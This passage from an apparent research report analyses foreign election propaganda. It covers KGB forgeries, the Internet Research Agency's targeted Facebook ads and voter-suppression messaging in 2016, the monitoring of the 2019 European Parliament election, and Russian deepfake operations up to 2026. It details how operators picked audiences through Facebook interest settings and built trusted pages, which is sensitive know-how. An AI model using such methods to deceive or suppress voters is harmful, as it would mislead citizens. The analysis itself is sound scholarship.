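| Kind of proof | Letters, rumours, a scientific-looking study | The politician's apparent face and voice |

AI also removes clues that a message is foreign. The KGB's faulty English helped expose the Klan letters, and a language model would have corrected it. Way and Casey found that Russia's interventions in neighbouring countries before 2015 often reflected a crude understanding of public opinion there. Levin argues that great powers seldom intervene without a local party or politician who can tell them what voters want. Advertising platforms now sell outsiders some of that knowledge, but they don't provide a local contact who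 can warn them that a message will backfire.

Feedback on foreign propaganda used to rely on the judgement of the officers running the campaign, who had an interest in good news. The KGB (1987) told the Bulgarians by telegram that Segal's writings had "gained considerable resonance in African countries" (Wilson Center translation). A platform's figures are more precise and arrive sooner, though they don't show how people voted either.

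Older operators often wanted the publicity that a dark ad avoids. CIA analysts thought the sender had timed the Klan letters for the US secretary of state's visit to Malaysia, when the travelling press would cover them. They also said the Soviets would often plant a story abroad and then repeat it in their own press to make both versions more believable. The AIDS story followed that pattern, and the KGB noted with satisfaction that foreign journalists were repeating it unprompted. In 1987 the CBS Evening News reported the accusation without asking the US government for a response. The maker of a deepfake that only selected voters see gives up this repetition by trusted outlets in exchange for secrecy.

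Deepfakes differ most from older propaganda in the kind of proof they offer. Readers of a letter or a study had to trust a document, and investigators could examine the Klan letters' spelling, letterhead and postmarks. A forger in 1984 could attribute invented words to a politician on paper, but could not easily let millions of people hear what sounded like the politician saying them.

### A change of scale or of kind

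Many of the other methods and aims are old. Cold War operators forged documents, impersonated extremists, and concealed their role by spreading claims through a newspaper and a biologist. They also tailored their messages to their audiences. Division was already an explicit aim. The Stasi's plan for its AIDS campaign included sparking "domestic political controversies in the USA". The Russians who posed as Americans on social media in 2016 continued this tradition.

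Sceptics conclude that technology has changed only the scale of foreign propaganda. *Inside Job*, a War on the Rocks article on foreign influence in American elections, quotes the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that attempts at mass persuasion nearly always fail. He notes that people also feared radio and television as tools of mind control, yet getting anyone to accept an unwelcome view remained hard. War on the Rocks also argues that popular accounts overstate how new foreign interference is and how many people it reaches online. Way and Casey call Russian information warfare "often a drop in the bucket" in democracies with competitive politics and lively media. The historical data are consistent with this. In *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, Levin (2025) extended the dataset to 2014, adding 37 percent more cases, and found no change in the effect of interventions after the Cold War.

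But convincing deepfakes did not yet exist in 2014. The argument that foreign propaganda has changed in kind starts from the power that Chesney and Citron attribute to video. Also, no Cold War operation described here was both large and private. The Klan letters reached only about twenty chosen recipients, and the AIDS story reached millions in full view of the US government. A campaign of dark ads could in principle be both large and private.

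## The 2016 US election: advertising records and studies of exposed voters

The KGB exploited American racism with the Klan letters and with forged letters to 60 Black organisations, which described invented atrocities by the Jewish Defense League, a militant group. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* cites the letters to Black organisations as a precedent for the work of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company behind the fake American accounts of 2016. Unlike the KGB, the agency could pay a platform to show a message to the Americans it chose, and the platform kept a record of those choices.

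The Senate Intelligence Committee published its volume on social media in October 2019. It drew on an indictment and the final report from Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation of Russia's role in the election, and on two studies of data that Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company had supplied. New Knowledge (2019), a cybersecurity company, produced one study under its research director, Renée DiResta. Phil Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute and John Kelly of the analytics company Graphika led the other. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee had already published the ads themselves in May 2018. A weakness of all this evidence is that investigators relied on the companies to identify the Russian accounts. The Senate committee acknowledged that the full scope of the activity remains unknown.

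### The agency's staff, backers and aims

By April 2014 the agency had a department that worked only on the American public, and by July 2016 that department had more than 80 employees. Two employees toured nine states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. Another operative, posing as an American, talked to a grassroots organisation in Texas and learned to concentrate on "purple states like Colorado, Virginia & Florida", where either party might win.

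The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the Russian government assigned the agency its work and supported it. It pointed to the agency's owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, who directed and financed the work and had close ties to senior officials, including President Vladimir Putin. It also found that the agency's actions matched other Russian efforts against the election. Moscow denied involvement. Many passages in the published volume are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence.

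The committee found that the agency wanted to harm Hillary Clinton's chances and help Donald Trump. Managers told staff to "use any opportunity to criticize Hillary", and accounts posing as left-wing and right-wing Americans both attacked her. Yet only about 7 percent of the agency's Facebook posts, and 77 of the 1,519 ads that people saw before the election, named either candidate.

According to the committee, operators spent most of their effort making their invented Americans believable. A page called Army of Jesus, with more than 216,000 followers, posted almost only devotional messages in the last week of October 2016. On 1 November it posted a false claim that Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to devotional messages. A page needs few false political posts if its followers already trust it.

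But the agency also had aims beyond the election result. Its activity rose after election day, by 59 percent on Facebook and 238 percent on Instagram. According to Courthouse News, the Oxford and Graphika researchers found that its Facebook advertising peaked in April 2017, five months after the vote. In November 2016 it organised one New York rally in support of Trump and another against him, which a campaign meant only to elect him would have had little reason to do.

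### Paid ads and ordinary posts

Early press coverage focused on the ads, which were a small part of the operation. The agency spent about $100,000 on them over two years, while its operating costs were about $1.25 million a month. If costs stayed at that level, the ads accounted for about a third of one percent of the budget. The table uses the companies' own estimates, as the Senate Intelligence Committee reported them. An engagement is a like, share, comment or similar reaction.

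| Channel | Volume | People reached | Engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram ads | 3,393 ads | 11.4 million | Not given |
| Facebook posts | About 61,500 | Up to 126 million | 76.5 million |
| Instagram posts | About 116,000 | 20 million | 187 million |
| Twitter | 10.4 million tweets, over half of them in Russian | Not given | 72 million |

DiResta's team thought the 20 million figure for Instagram was probably too low. The figure of 126 million includes everyone who may have come across at least one post between 2015 and 2017. American Facebook users produced more than 1.1 billion likes, posts, comments and shares about Trump in the last month of the campaign, about 14 times as many as the agency's Facebook posts drew in over two years.

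The details of the ads make them look even less important. In *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads*, Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues (2018) analysed the 3,517 ads in the House release, slightly more than Facebook counted. The average ad cost $34.50 and had 11,536 views. In total, the ads had about 40 million views, or three to four for each person reached. A tenth of the ads accounted for 72 percent of the views, and about a quarter reached nobody. Facebook estimated that 56 percent of views came after the election.

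Even so, the ads helped the agency reach people for free, because some invited users to follow its Facebook pages and followers then received the pages' ordinary posts. Facebook also admitted that its recommendation system sometimes suggested the agency's pages to people who followed similar ones. About 3.3 million users eventually followed the agency's pages. The operators therefore had to pay for audience selection only once, and people who agreed with a page's theme then chose to follow it.

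The page names show how the agency tailored its material to each group. Stop A.I. (short for "Stop All Invaders") was for opponents of immigration, Blacktivist for Black Americans, Brown Power for Latinos, LGBT United for gay and transgender people, and Heart of Texas for people who wanted Texas to secede.

In May 2016 the agency set two of these audiences against each other. It advertised a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston at noon on 21 May through Heart of Texas, which eventually had more than 250,000 followers. It advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time through United Muslims of America, which had more than 325,000. The two sets of ads cost $200 in total, and neither mentioned the other event. Both groups came, the confrontation turned into verbal attacks, and local news covered it live.

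### Places, interests and two ads

Each record in the House release contains the ad's image and text, the page it linked to, the price in roubles, the number of views and clicks, the dates, and the audience settings. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by age, sex, location, interests and behaviour, or by uploading a list of names and contact details.

The agency never uploaded such a list, which would have let it reach named voters. Facebook called its targeting "relatively rudimentary". Only 760 of the agency's ads were targeted by location, and they named locations 1,673 times in total. Of these mentions, 543 were of places in swing states and 342 were of areas with large Black populations. Howard and Kelly's team concluded that race mattered more to the agency than a state's importance in the election, since the ads usually went to cities with long-established Black communities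 or places where police violence had led to protests. The two aims could coincide, however. In Wisconsin and Michigan, which Trump won by less than one point, the agency ran 87 location-based ads before the election, overwhelmingly about police brutality.

The advertisers targeted people mainly by their interests. Among the 905 most prominent ads, Ribeiro and colleagues found 497 targeting attributes, and 78 percent of the ads combined at least two. The most common were African-American history and the civil rights movement, which appeared in 295 ads.

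Kim and colleagues describe the targeting settings of an ad that the agency ran in the name of a Black group. The ad told readers to boycott the election and included the words "No one represents Black people. Don't go to vote." The agency asked Facebook to show it to people interested in Martin Luther King Jr., Malcolm X, African-American history, the African-American civil rights movement and the 2016 presidential election. None of these settings specifies race, but the first four are guesses at who is Black, and the last picks out people who follow the election and so might otherwise vote. Many white teachers and history readers would also match, so the agency must have paid for some views by people outside its intended audience.

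Another ad, number 1915 in the House archive, combined 13 interests, including Islam, Ramadan and Islamism. Ribeiro and colleagues looked up each interest in Facebook's advertising tool and found that every one was suggested for at least one of the others. About 64 percent of the prominent ads used three or more interests that Facebook suggested in this way. An operator in St Petersburg could therefore start with one obvious word and add Facebook's suggestions, without knowing anything about American Muslims. One drawback is that an interest in "Islamism" does not distinguish a believer from someone who is afraid of Islam. A local adviser would probably have removed it.

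### The concentration on Black Americans

The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agency targeted no group of Americans more than Black Americans. More than 66 percent of its Facebook ads contained a term related to race. Five of its ten most popular Instagram accounts dealt with Black issues, and 96 percent of its YouTube material concerned race and police brutality. DiResta's team counted dozens of pages or accounts aimed at Black Americans and one or two for each of the other ethnic and religious groups.

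The Blacktivist page drew 11.2 million engagements, about 15 percent of the total for the agency's Facebook pages. The most successful page, Stop A.I., drew nearly 12.5 million. White conservatives who opposed immigration responded just as strongly, so the agency's focus on Black Americans doesn't prove that they were unusually easy to provoke.

Price may have been one reason for the choice. In the totals that Ribeiro and colleagues compiled, ads for the page Being Patriotic accounted for 6.5 percent of the spending and 1.7 percent of the views. Ads for one of two Blacktivist pages accounted for 5.4 percent of the spending and 10.8 percent of the views, nearly eight times as many views per dollar. The records don't explain the difference. Facebook's auction favoured ads that people were predicted to respond to, and the agency may have written better ones for this audience.

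The operators also collected personal information from Black-owned businesses in Cleveland through a page called Black4Black, offering free promotion in exchange. They paid an activist about $700 to teach 12 self-defence classes in a park under the name BlackFist. The participants believed they were dealing with other Americans.

As the election approached, the agency used some of this material to tell Black voters to stay at home. DiResta told the committee that the agency's groups for Black Americans carried messages claiming that their votes made no difference, or that a vote for Jill Stein, the Green Party's candidate, would not be wasted. The committee also cites an analysis of the ads by Young Mie Kim, a researcher on digital advertising at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who found no comparable effort to keep right-wing voters at home. Howard found that the agency encouraged right-wing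 voters to support Trump.

### Whether the audiences left out people who would object

The sender of a dark ad runs the least risk when nobody who sees it complains. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the agency's targeting prevented complaints. They took the 485 most prominent ads from before the election and showed them to 2,886 Americans in three surveys, ten ads to each person. In one survey people said whether they would report each ad to the platform, in another whether they approved of it, and in the third which of its claims were false.

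In 73 percent of cases, at least a fifth of respondents would have reported the ad. Liberals were more likely to report an ad that called illegal immigrants parasites, while conservatives were more likely to report an ad for a march against police brutality. Ribeiro and colleagues measured how divisive each ad was by taking the gap between the average liberal and average conservative answers as a share of the largest possible gap. The mean was 0.24 for reporting, 0.34 for approval and 0.17 for false claims.

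These averages partly reflect chance, because only about 15 people, including roughly six liberals and six conservatives, judged each ad on each question. Even if both groups were equally likely to report an ad, at 30 percent, groups this small would differ by about 0.2 on average through luck. The surveys are good evidence that some of the ads were sharply divisive, but not that the typical one was.

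Ribeiro and colleagues then entered the settings of the prominent ads into Facebook's advertising tool, without running the ads, and noted Facebook's estimate of who matched them. Black users were overrepresented in the audiences of about 70 percent of the ads, and liberals in about 82 percent. The political groups that an ad's targeting favoured were slightly less likely to report it. The correlation was −0.17 for liberals and −0.15 for conservatives, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so targeting accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in reporting. Targeting correlated more strongly with approval of the ads, at 0.41 for liberals and 0.32 for conservatives. It had no significant correlation with spotting false claims.

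The agency's ads therefore tended to go to people who liked them, and such people complain a little less. A shoe company's ads would show the same pattern, so the test cannot show whether the operators deliberately excluded likely complainers. The test also covers people who matched the targeting settings in 2018, not the matching users whom Facebook's auction selected to see the ads in 2016. If the auction worked in 2016 as Ali and colleagues found in 2019, it would have shifted the audience further towards sympathisers without any effort by the agency.

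Ribeiro and colleagues also found that people clicked on a typical ad 10.8 percent of the times they saw it, against an industry average of 0.9 percent, and concluded that the targeting was very efficient. Some of the difference must come from what was advertised, because retailers and insurers are selling something, while the agency offered free pages about subjects people already cared about. A click also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

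### Targeting without deepfakes

The foreign actor behind the operation used deliberate targeting but apparently no deepfakes. Ribeiro and colleagues describe every ad as an image with text. The Senate committee describes invented personas, falsified news articles, slogans and automated accounts, but does not mention AI-made video or audio of a real person in its account of the agency's methods. The dates also fit, because the word "deepfake" came into use only at the end of 2017, after the last ads in the House release had run in August and the platforms had suspended the known accounts by the end of autumn. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, and does not include a forensic search of every video the agency posted.

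The agency came closest to a fake Clinton at its "Florida Goes Trump" rallies in August 2016, for which it paid Americans to portray her in costume as a prisoner in a cage on the back of a truck. Its false claim about the Pledge of Allegiance was plain text in capital letters. With today's tools, the agency could have used the same page to give the same followers a fake recording of her voice, without changing anything else in the operation.

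### Studies of Twitter users

Reach and clicks don't show whether the campaign changed anyone's views or behavior. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the election. The polling company YouGov surveyed them three times between April and the end of October 2016 and asked afterwards whether and how they had voted. Eady and colleagues collected the tweets of every account these users followed during the eight months before the vote, 1.2 billion in all, and picked out posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian. They could tell which posts users might have seen, but not which ones they read.

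About 63 percent of the users had at least one post from the agency in their feed, which suggests that about 32 million Americans did. But 1 percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most of the agency's posts reached users because someone they followed had shared them. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, and they needed the least persuading to vote for Trump.

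Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before the campaign with their answers at its end, which removes the influence of traits that stay constant, such as sex or upbringing. People with more of the posts in their feeds had not moved further towards Trump's positions on eight issues, among them the border wall and a ban on Muslim travellers. The estimated links with exposure averaged 0.05 standard deviations for positions and 0.06 for how far apart people thought the candidates were. For 17 of 18 outcomes, the data ruled out a link larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That is a loose limit, since the gains from false denials in the experiments on the liar's dividend were about that size.

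Exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in voting for Trump, which is close to zero. The 90 percent range ran from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Eady and colleagues compare this range with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his closest, but Kim and colleagues list narrower margins of 0.72 points in Pennsylvania and 0.27 in Michigan. An effect at the very top of the range would have exceeded all three margins, and Clinton needed to win several such states to win the election. Such an effect is unlikely, but a national sample of 1,496 people includes too few Michigan voters to rule it out there.

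An earlier study of Twitter users by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) also found no substantial effect. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in late 2017 and again a month later, tracking six measures of political attitudes and behaviour, and used Twitter's records to see who had interacted with the agency's accounts. Eady and colleagues point out that the study took place a year after the election, covered a single month, and came after Twitter had removed many of the accounts. People also chose whether to interact with the accounts, so those who did may already have differed from those who didn't.

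Some weaker evidence points the other way. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Ruck and others in which every 25,000 additional retweets of the agency's posts predicted a one percent rise in Trump's polling. News that pleased Trump's supporters could have raised both. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* mentions a working paper that found a correlation between contact from the agency's automated accounts and later changes in how often, and in what tone, people tweeted.

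The two null results are weak evidence about the effect of the agency's targeted advertising. Both come from studies of ordinary Twitter posts, and committed Republicans were the most exposed to them. The agency directed its ads at Black Americans and liberals on Facebook and Instagram, and its Instagram accounts drew more than twice as many engagements as its tweets. Eady and colleagues also excluded images and videos and did not examine the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Clinton's campaign chairman. They suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, since doubts about the 2016 result damaged trust in elections.

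### Ads that discouraged voting

Kim and colleagues studied paid Facebook ads and turnout, which the Twitter research did not cover. Roughly 13,500 volunteers ran the recording software from 28 September 2016 to election day. Kim and colleagues identified 59,771 suppression ads in the recordings, all from sponsors that had not reported any campaign activity to the federal authorities. Commercial firms then matched the volunteers to official voter files, which record whether a person voted. These files are more reliable than people's own reports, because people often claim to have voted when they haven't. Few studies of online propaganda have such a good measure of turnout.

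Non-white people received most of these ads, especially in closely contested states and in counties where white people were a minority. *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, a university news article by Barncard, reports that non-white people there got nearly ten times as many as white people in white-majority counties elsewhere. Differences in income and education did not explain the pattern.

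To estimate the effect of suppression ads on turnout, Kim and colleagues weighted the people who had not seen the ads to match the exposed group on 35 characteristics, including party, income and past voting. Turnout was 67.75 percent among the unexposed and 65.89 percent among the exposed, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. To check that the gap did not simply reflect earlier voting habits, they ran the same comparison on 2012 turnout, and the result held.

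Other comparisons weaken this finding. Turnout among exposed people was still lower than among people who had seen other political ads, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was also no significant difference between exposed people and those who had seen no political ads. Seeing ordinary political ads was associated with higher turnout, so part of the original gap may reflect campaigns bringing out voters in the comparison group.

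Facebook helps decide who sees an ad. Kim and colleagues overlook this when they argue that exposure is free of self-selection because the advertiser chooses the viewer. If Facebook showed boycott ads to people who had responded to similar material before, it would have selected people who were already disillusioned. The 35 characteristics would capture some of that, but probably not all.

The estimated loss is about 4.7 million votes nationally. That is roughly 1.9 percent of the country's 245 million adults, so the calculation treats every adult as if they had seen a suppression ad. The true number would be smaller even if the effect is real.

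Non-white voters who saw the ads in minority-white counties of closely contested states were 14.2 percentage points less likely to vote than unexposed white people in white-majority counties of other states. But white turnout in 2016 was about 12 points higher than non-white turnout, so this comparison mixes the ads' effect with an existing gap. Within the targeted group, Kim and colleagues estimate an effect of 17.3 points, though they warn that some subgroup estimates are imprecise.

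An effect of that size is hard to reconcile with experimental evidence. *A comment on "A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment"* (Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) summarises a trial of an eight-month Democratic-leaning advertising programme in five closely contested states in 2020. The programme had no average effect on turnout, though it made Biden's supporters 0.4 points more likely to vote and Trump's 0.3 points less likely. The ads didn't tell anyone to boycott the election, so the trial cannot rule out a larger effect from messages that did. Still, 17.3 points is more than forty times the larger of the two effects in the trial.

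It is also uncertain how many of the suppression ads were Russian. Barncard reports that congressional investigators traced many of them to the Internet Research Agency, but the agency's share appears to have been small. The ads that Facebook identified as the agency's had about 18 million views across the country before the election. If the 13,500 volunteers saw them at the national rate, they would have seen about 1,000 in total, but they recorded 59,771 suppression ads. Either Facebook failed to identify most of the Russian ads, or nearly all of the suppression ads came from other sponsors, some of them presumably American. Kim and colleagues mention one American, a Florida man who posed as the Clinton campaign that year and told people that they could vote from home.

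## The 2019 European Parliament election: what official and independent monitoring found

After Russia's operations around the 2016 US election, European officials feared similar ones against the European Parliament election of 23 to 26 May 2019. Facebook had given American investigators a set of Russian ads with their audience settings, but European officials never received a comparable set. They had to rely mostly on news stories, public posts and the platforms' summaries of their own removals.

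### Two findings that seem to conflict

On 14 June 2019, the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief jointly published the *Report on the implementation of the Action Plan Against Disinformation*. They reported "continued and sustained disinformation activity" by Russian sources, which they believed was meant to keep people from voting and to sway those who did. They also wrote that the evidence available at the time had not revealed "a distinct cross-border disinformation campaign" from outside the EU that specifically targeted this election.

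When a journalist asked whether this was a contradiction, Julian King, the commissioner for security, answered that the meddling was "increasingly locally focused", according to *EU* (2019), a news report by the German broadcaster DW. The joint communication likewise describes a move from large operations to smaller local ones that are harder to detect.

Both findings can be true because Russian outlets attack the EU all year round. A distinct campaign would also have a common plan, activity in several countries and a connection to this particular vote. A later background paper, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), describes systematic, long-term disinformation that began in known state-controlled outlets and continued through the election period. Social media users and people inside the EU then spread it further.

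The claim that Russian sources wanted to suppress turnout is less well supported. The joint communication cites no orders, payments or testimony, and seems to base the claim on the stories themselves. One story was that the Parliament's powers are irrelevant and that lobbyists control it. Someone who spreads that story may want people to stay at home, or may equally want them to vote for a party that opposes the EU.

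Other stories presented the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in April as a sign of Christian decline, or blamed the collapse of Austria's government in May on a "European deep state" and on German and Spanish security services. Migration and national sovereignty came up repeatedly. DW also reported that a prominent Twitter account suggested the EU had Nazi roots. The joint communication does not list the countries that Russian sources targeted, but King told reporters that they included countries where populists were gaining ground, such as Poland. Politicians inside the EU often adopted the same tactics and stories, which made it harder to tell where a story had started.

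Russia denied meddling. Coda Story's *Russia denies meddling in the 2019 European Parliament elections* (2019) reported that Alexander Venediktov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, called it "completely absurd" to say that Russia was deeply interested in a victory for right-wing parties. He was responding to a claim in the Western media, and his quoted remarks do not mention turnout.

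### Why the number of cases doubled

The East Strategic Communication Task Force, a unit of the EU's foreign service, records disinformation that it attributes to Russian sources. It documented 998 cases from January 2019, compared with 434 in the same period of 2018. The analyst Jakub Kalenský concluded that Kremlin disinformation "has actually doubled" and that the EU's measures had therefore deterred nobody.

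The count cannot support that conclusion, because the Task Force was also searching more thoroughly. The joint communication says that a larger budget had helped it to widen its work and develop professional monitoring. As a hypothetical example, if Russian sources had published 2,170 false stories in each period, a unit that caught 20 percent of them would have recorded 434 cases, and one that caught 46 percent would have recorded 998. The Commission did not say how much the monitoring had grown, so the real change in the number of false stories is unknown. For the same reason, the count doesn't support the Commission's claim that its measures had helped to deter attacks.

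The count also does not measure influence, because a story adds one case whether ten people or a million read it. The Commission did not limit the count to stories about the election.

### Record turnout

The joint communication put turnout at 50.97 percent, the highest in 20 years. The European Commission's *Report on the 2019 elections to the European Parliament* (2020) gives the final figure as 50.66 percent, which it describes as a 25-year high and the first increase since 1979. Turnout in 2014 had been 42.61 percent. Turnout rose most in Poland, which King had named as an example of a Russian target.

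This doesn't prove that efforts to suppress voting failed, since turnout might have risen even further without them. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *EU says Russian groups meddled in elections* noted that the Commission did not assess whether the disinformation affected how people voted. A post-election survey offers some indirect evidence. If stories about a powerless Parliament had kept many people at home, more non-voters than in 2014 should have said that voting changes nothing. In the 2019 survey, 14 percent gave that reason, and the Commission saw no major change since 2014 in why people abstained. But an EU-wide survey could easily miss an effect in one region.

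### Links on Twitter and pages on Facebook

For *Junk News During the EU Parliamentary Elections*, the independent researchers Marchal, Kollanyi and colleagues (2019) collected 584,062 tweets with election hashtags in seven languages between 5 and 20 April. About 138,000 of the tweets contained a link. Nine multilingual coders classified the websites that people had shared at least five times, with two coders judging each site. These sites accounted for nearly 91 percent of the links. The researchers used "junk news" for ideologically extreme, misleading and factually incorrect material.

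Junk news accounted for 3.6 percent of the links and professional news for 33.9 percent. In the Polish sample, 21 percent were junk news and 13 percent professional news, although the Polish and Swedish samples were the smallest. Almost none of the links led to known Russian websites. Links to the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik made up less than 1 percent of the Swedish, French and German traffic. Most of the junk news came from domestic outlets.

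Individual junk news stories drew more engagement on Facebook than professional ones. The average story from the leading German junk sites drew 1,973 likes, comments and shares, compared with 315 for the leading professional sites. But professional news drew far more engagement in total. Facebook users shared stories from the Guardian 3.4 million times in a month, about 16 times as often as stories from all the top junk sites combined. Of the 20 junk stories with the most engagement, nine mentioned Muslims or Islam and only four criticised the EU or mentioned its leaders or parties.

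Marchal and colleagues stopped collecting tweets almost five weeks before the vote, and they could not classify the three-quarters of tweets that had no link. They also identified Russian sources only by web address, so a Russian operator who posed as a Pole and linked to a Polish site would have counted as domestic.

The campaign organisation Avaaz used donations from about 47,000 members to hire researchers, who spent three months searching public Facebook pages in Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Poland and Spain for deceptive networks. According to Avaaz's *Far Right Networks of Deception* (2019), the researchers reported 550 pages and groups and 328 personal profiles to Facebook for spreading false stories or using tactics such as fake accounts. Facebook removed 77 of the pages and groups, which had a total of 5.9 million followers.

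Avaaz estimated that people had viewed the removed pages' content 533 million times in three months. Facebook published view counts only for videos, so Avaaz calculated that videos got about 39.8 views for every like, comment or share, and multiplied the pages' recorded interactions by that number. The estimate assumes that pictures and text get as many views per interaction as videos do. Avaaz called it conservative because Facebook counted a video view only after three seconds.

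The Spanish pages produced 9.7 million of the 13.4 million interactions, and so about 72 percent of the estimated views. Facebook removed them on 23 April, five days before Spain's national election and a month before the European one, so most of the estimated views came from activity around the Spanish election. Avaaz later raised its estimate to 762 million views, after Facebook had removed 132 pages and groups. The joint communication cites almost the same number but attributes it to all the pages and groups Avaaz had reported by then, which numbered more than 600.

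Avaaz traced much of this activity to people inside the countries concerned. It named Spanish administrators who ran several pages through duplicate accounts, and found that one politician from the German far-right party AfD appeared to have several profiles. Some pages had gathered followers under a harmless name and then changed it. One Spanish page attracted people who wanted free films until 2017, when it became "Fight for Spain". Gathering followers this way is nearly the opposite of microtargeting, since an interest in free films is a poor guide to anyone's politics.

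### New rules for political ads

In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation. Facebook, Google and Twitter then began labelling political ads in the EU and adding them to searchable archives. In spring 2019 Facebook also began requiring advertisers to get separate authorisation in each country where they wanted to run political ads. This made it harder for anyone to buy political ads from abroad, including European parties, which complained that they would have to register in every member state to run one EU-wide campaign.

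Only Facebook extended its rules to ads about issues such as immigration. The other two platforms' rules covered only ads about candidates and elections, so their archives would have missed most ads like those the Internet Research Agency ran in 2016, which seldom named a candidate.

National media regulators checked the archives in 13 countries from 5 to 25 May. On 6 May they asked the three companies for every ad, political or not, that would run between 13 and 18 May, so they could look for unlabelled political ads. The companies replied on 23 and 24 May, after voting had begun, and none supplied the data. ERGA, the regulators' EU-wide group, concluded in its *Report of the activities carried out to assist the European Commission* (2019) that the archives were incomplete and that some political ads had no label. In *Cracking the Code*, an evaluation for the research organisation Institute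 for Strategic Dialogue, Colliver (2020) credited the code with progress on political advertising but thought that self-regulation and weak enforcement had limited it. The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising has since made transparency a legal duty.

These gaps matter because a foreign government that hid behind a local front would be among the buyers least likely to appear in the archive. Such archives mainly contain ads from buyers who declared themselves, plus any others that the platform caught.

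### Whether the election meets the three conditions

The record shows foreign activity, but no covert operation that anyone has confidently attributed to a foreign state. The clearest sign of a hidden foreign presence is Facebook's report that it acted against 1,574 pages, groups and accounts based outside the EU, and 168 inside it, for deceptive behaviour aimed at member states. An account outside the EU need not belong to a government, though, and the joint communication does not specify which countries these accounts came from or whether they posted about the election.

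A year later, the European Commission wrote that "no large-scale covert interference operation" had so far come to light. A footnote in the staff paper adds that the data needed to establish the extent of foreign involvement "is not available". The paper also describes brief attacks that overloaded websites offering official advice on the election in countries including Finland and Czechia. The attacks would count as interference if a foreign state was responsible, but the paper does not name the attackers.

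The official reviews name no foreign campaign that paid for targeted ads. The staff paper says that "targeted communications" on social media amplified divisive stories, but it doesn't identify a sender, ad or audience. Facebook acted against about 1.2 million ads in the EU over five months, for reasons such as low quality, misleading content and evasion of its systems. The published figures don't show how many were political or foreign.

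The official reviews report no deepfakes either. The closest example in Avaaz's investigation is a set of doctored images showing Pablo Iglesias, leader of the Spanish left-wing party Podemos, giving a Nazi salute. Avaaz does not say that they were made with AI, and it linked the network that shared them to people in Spain. The lack of deepfakes is not surprising, because Dobber and colleagues found it laborious to make one that year.

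The lack of reports is better evidence against deepfakes than against dark ads. Journalists and rival parties would probably have noticed a fake video of a well-known politician if it had spread widely, but a few dark ads could have run unnoticed, and the regulators had no means of checking for them.

### Why researchers still refer to this election

The 2019 vote is a useful test of what happens when an operation is widely expected, although it is not an example of microtargeted deepfakes. The European Commission's *Action Plan against Disinformation*, from December 2018, presented the platforms' code as protection especially for this election. Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner, said afterwards that there had been "no big bang moment" like the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The evidence doesn't establish whether preparation discouraged an attack, an attack went undetected, or Russia never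 planned one.

The election was also the first EU-wide test of the platforms' political-ad rules. Regulators failed to obtain the data, which showed how little outsiders could verify.

More than 15,000 candidates competed for 751 seats in 28 national contests, each with its own party lists, campaign rules and languages. People watching the EU as a whole could therefore miss an operation in one country. However, such an operation could change only a limited number of seats. Britain, which was still in the EU, elected 73 members. If a foreign operation had shifted the vote there by 3 percentage points, the average effect that Levin estimated for help from a great power, it would have moved about two seats.

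The European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) again describes a vote without major incidents, although officials detected various cases of foreign information manipulation.

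## Foreign operations that used deepfakes or paid targeting, 2023 to 2026

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Russian operations released AI-made videos to discredit Democratic candidates. Two years earlier, another Russian operation had bought ads on social media and written down which American voters it wanted to reach. Several of the cases examined here nearly meet the three conditions for a combined campaign, but none clearly meets all three.

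Researchers know the operations by nicknames. Matryoshka, also called Operation Overload and Storm-1679, spreads fake news reports and celebrity videos through automated accounts. Storm-1516 stages false testimony and passes it to influencers. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number as a provisional label for a group it is tracking. Doppelganger copied the websites of real news organisations. The table also covers a criminal case over Russian money for American commentators, a TikTok network in Moldova, and GoLaxy, a Chinese company that compiled profiles of American politicians.

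| Operation | Foreign actor | Synthetic media | Deliberate targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, US 2026 | Researchers attribute it to Russia | Yes, celebrity deepfakes | Not shown |
| Storm-1516, Texas 2026 | Researchers attribute it to Russian operators, with "likely" as the usual wording | Very probably, with a swapped or generated face | Partly, through influencers with suitable followers |
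| Doppelganger, US 2024 | The US government attributes it to the Russian state and cites internal records | Partly, since AI helped to make some ads | Yes, with paid ads and lists of voter groups |
| RT and American commentators, 2024 | US prosecutors charged two employees of Russian state media | None alleged | Partly, through the commentators' followers |
| Matryoshka, Germany 2025 | Researchers attribute it to Russia | Yes, a cloned voice | Not shown |
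| TikTok network, Moldova 2025 | Journalists link it to Matryoshka | Yes, AI-made videos | By country only |
| GoLaxy | Chinese company with state ties | Not shown for the US | Profiles of individuals, but no known US campaign |

### Celebrity deepfakes in the 2026 midterms

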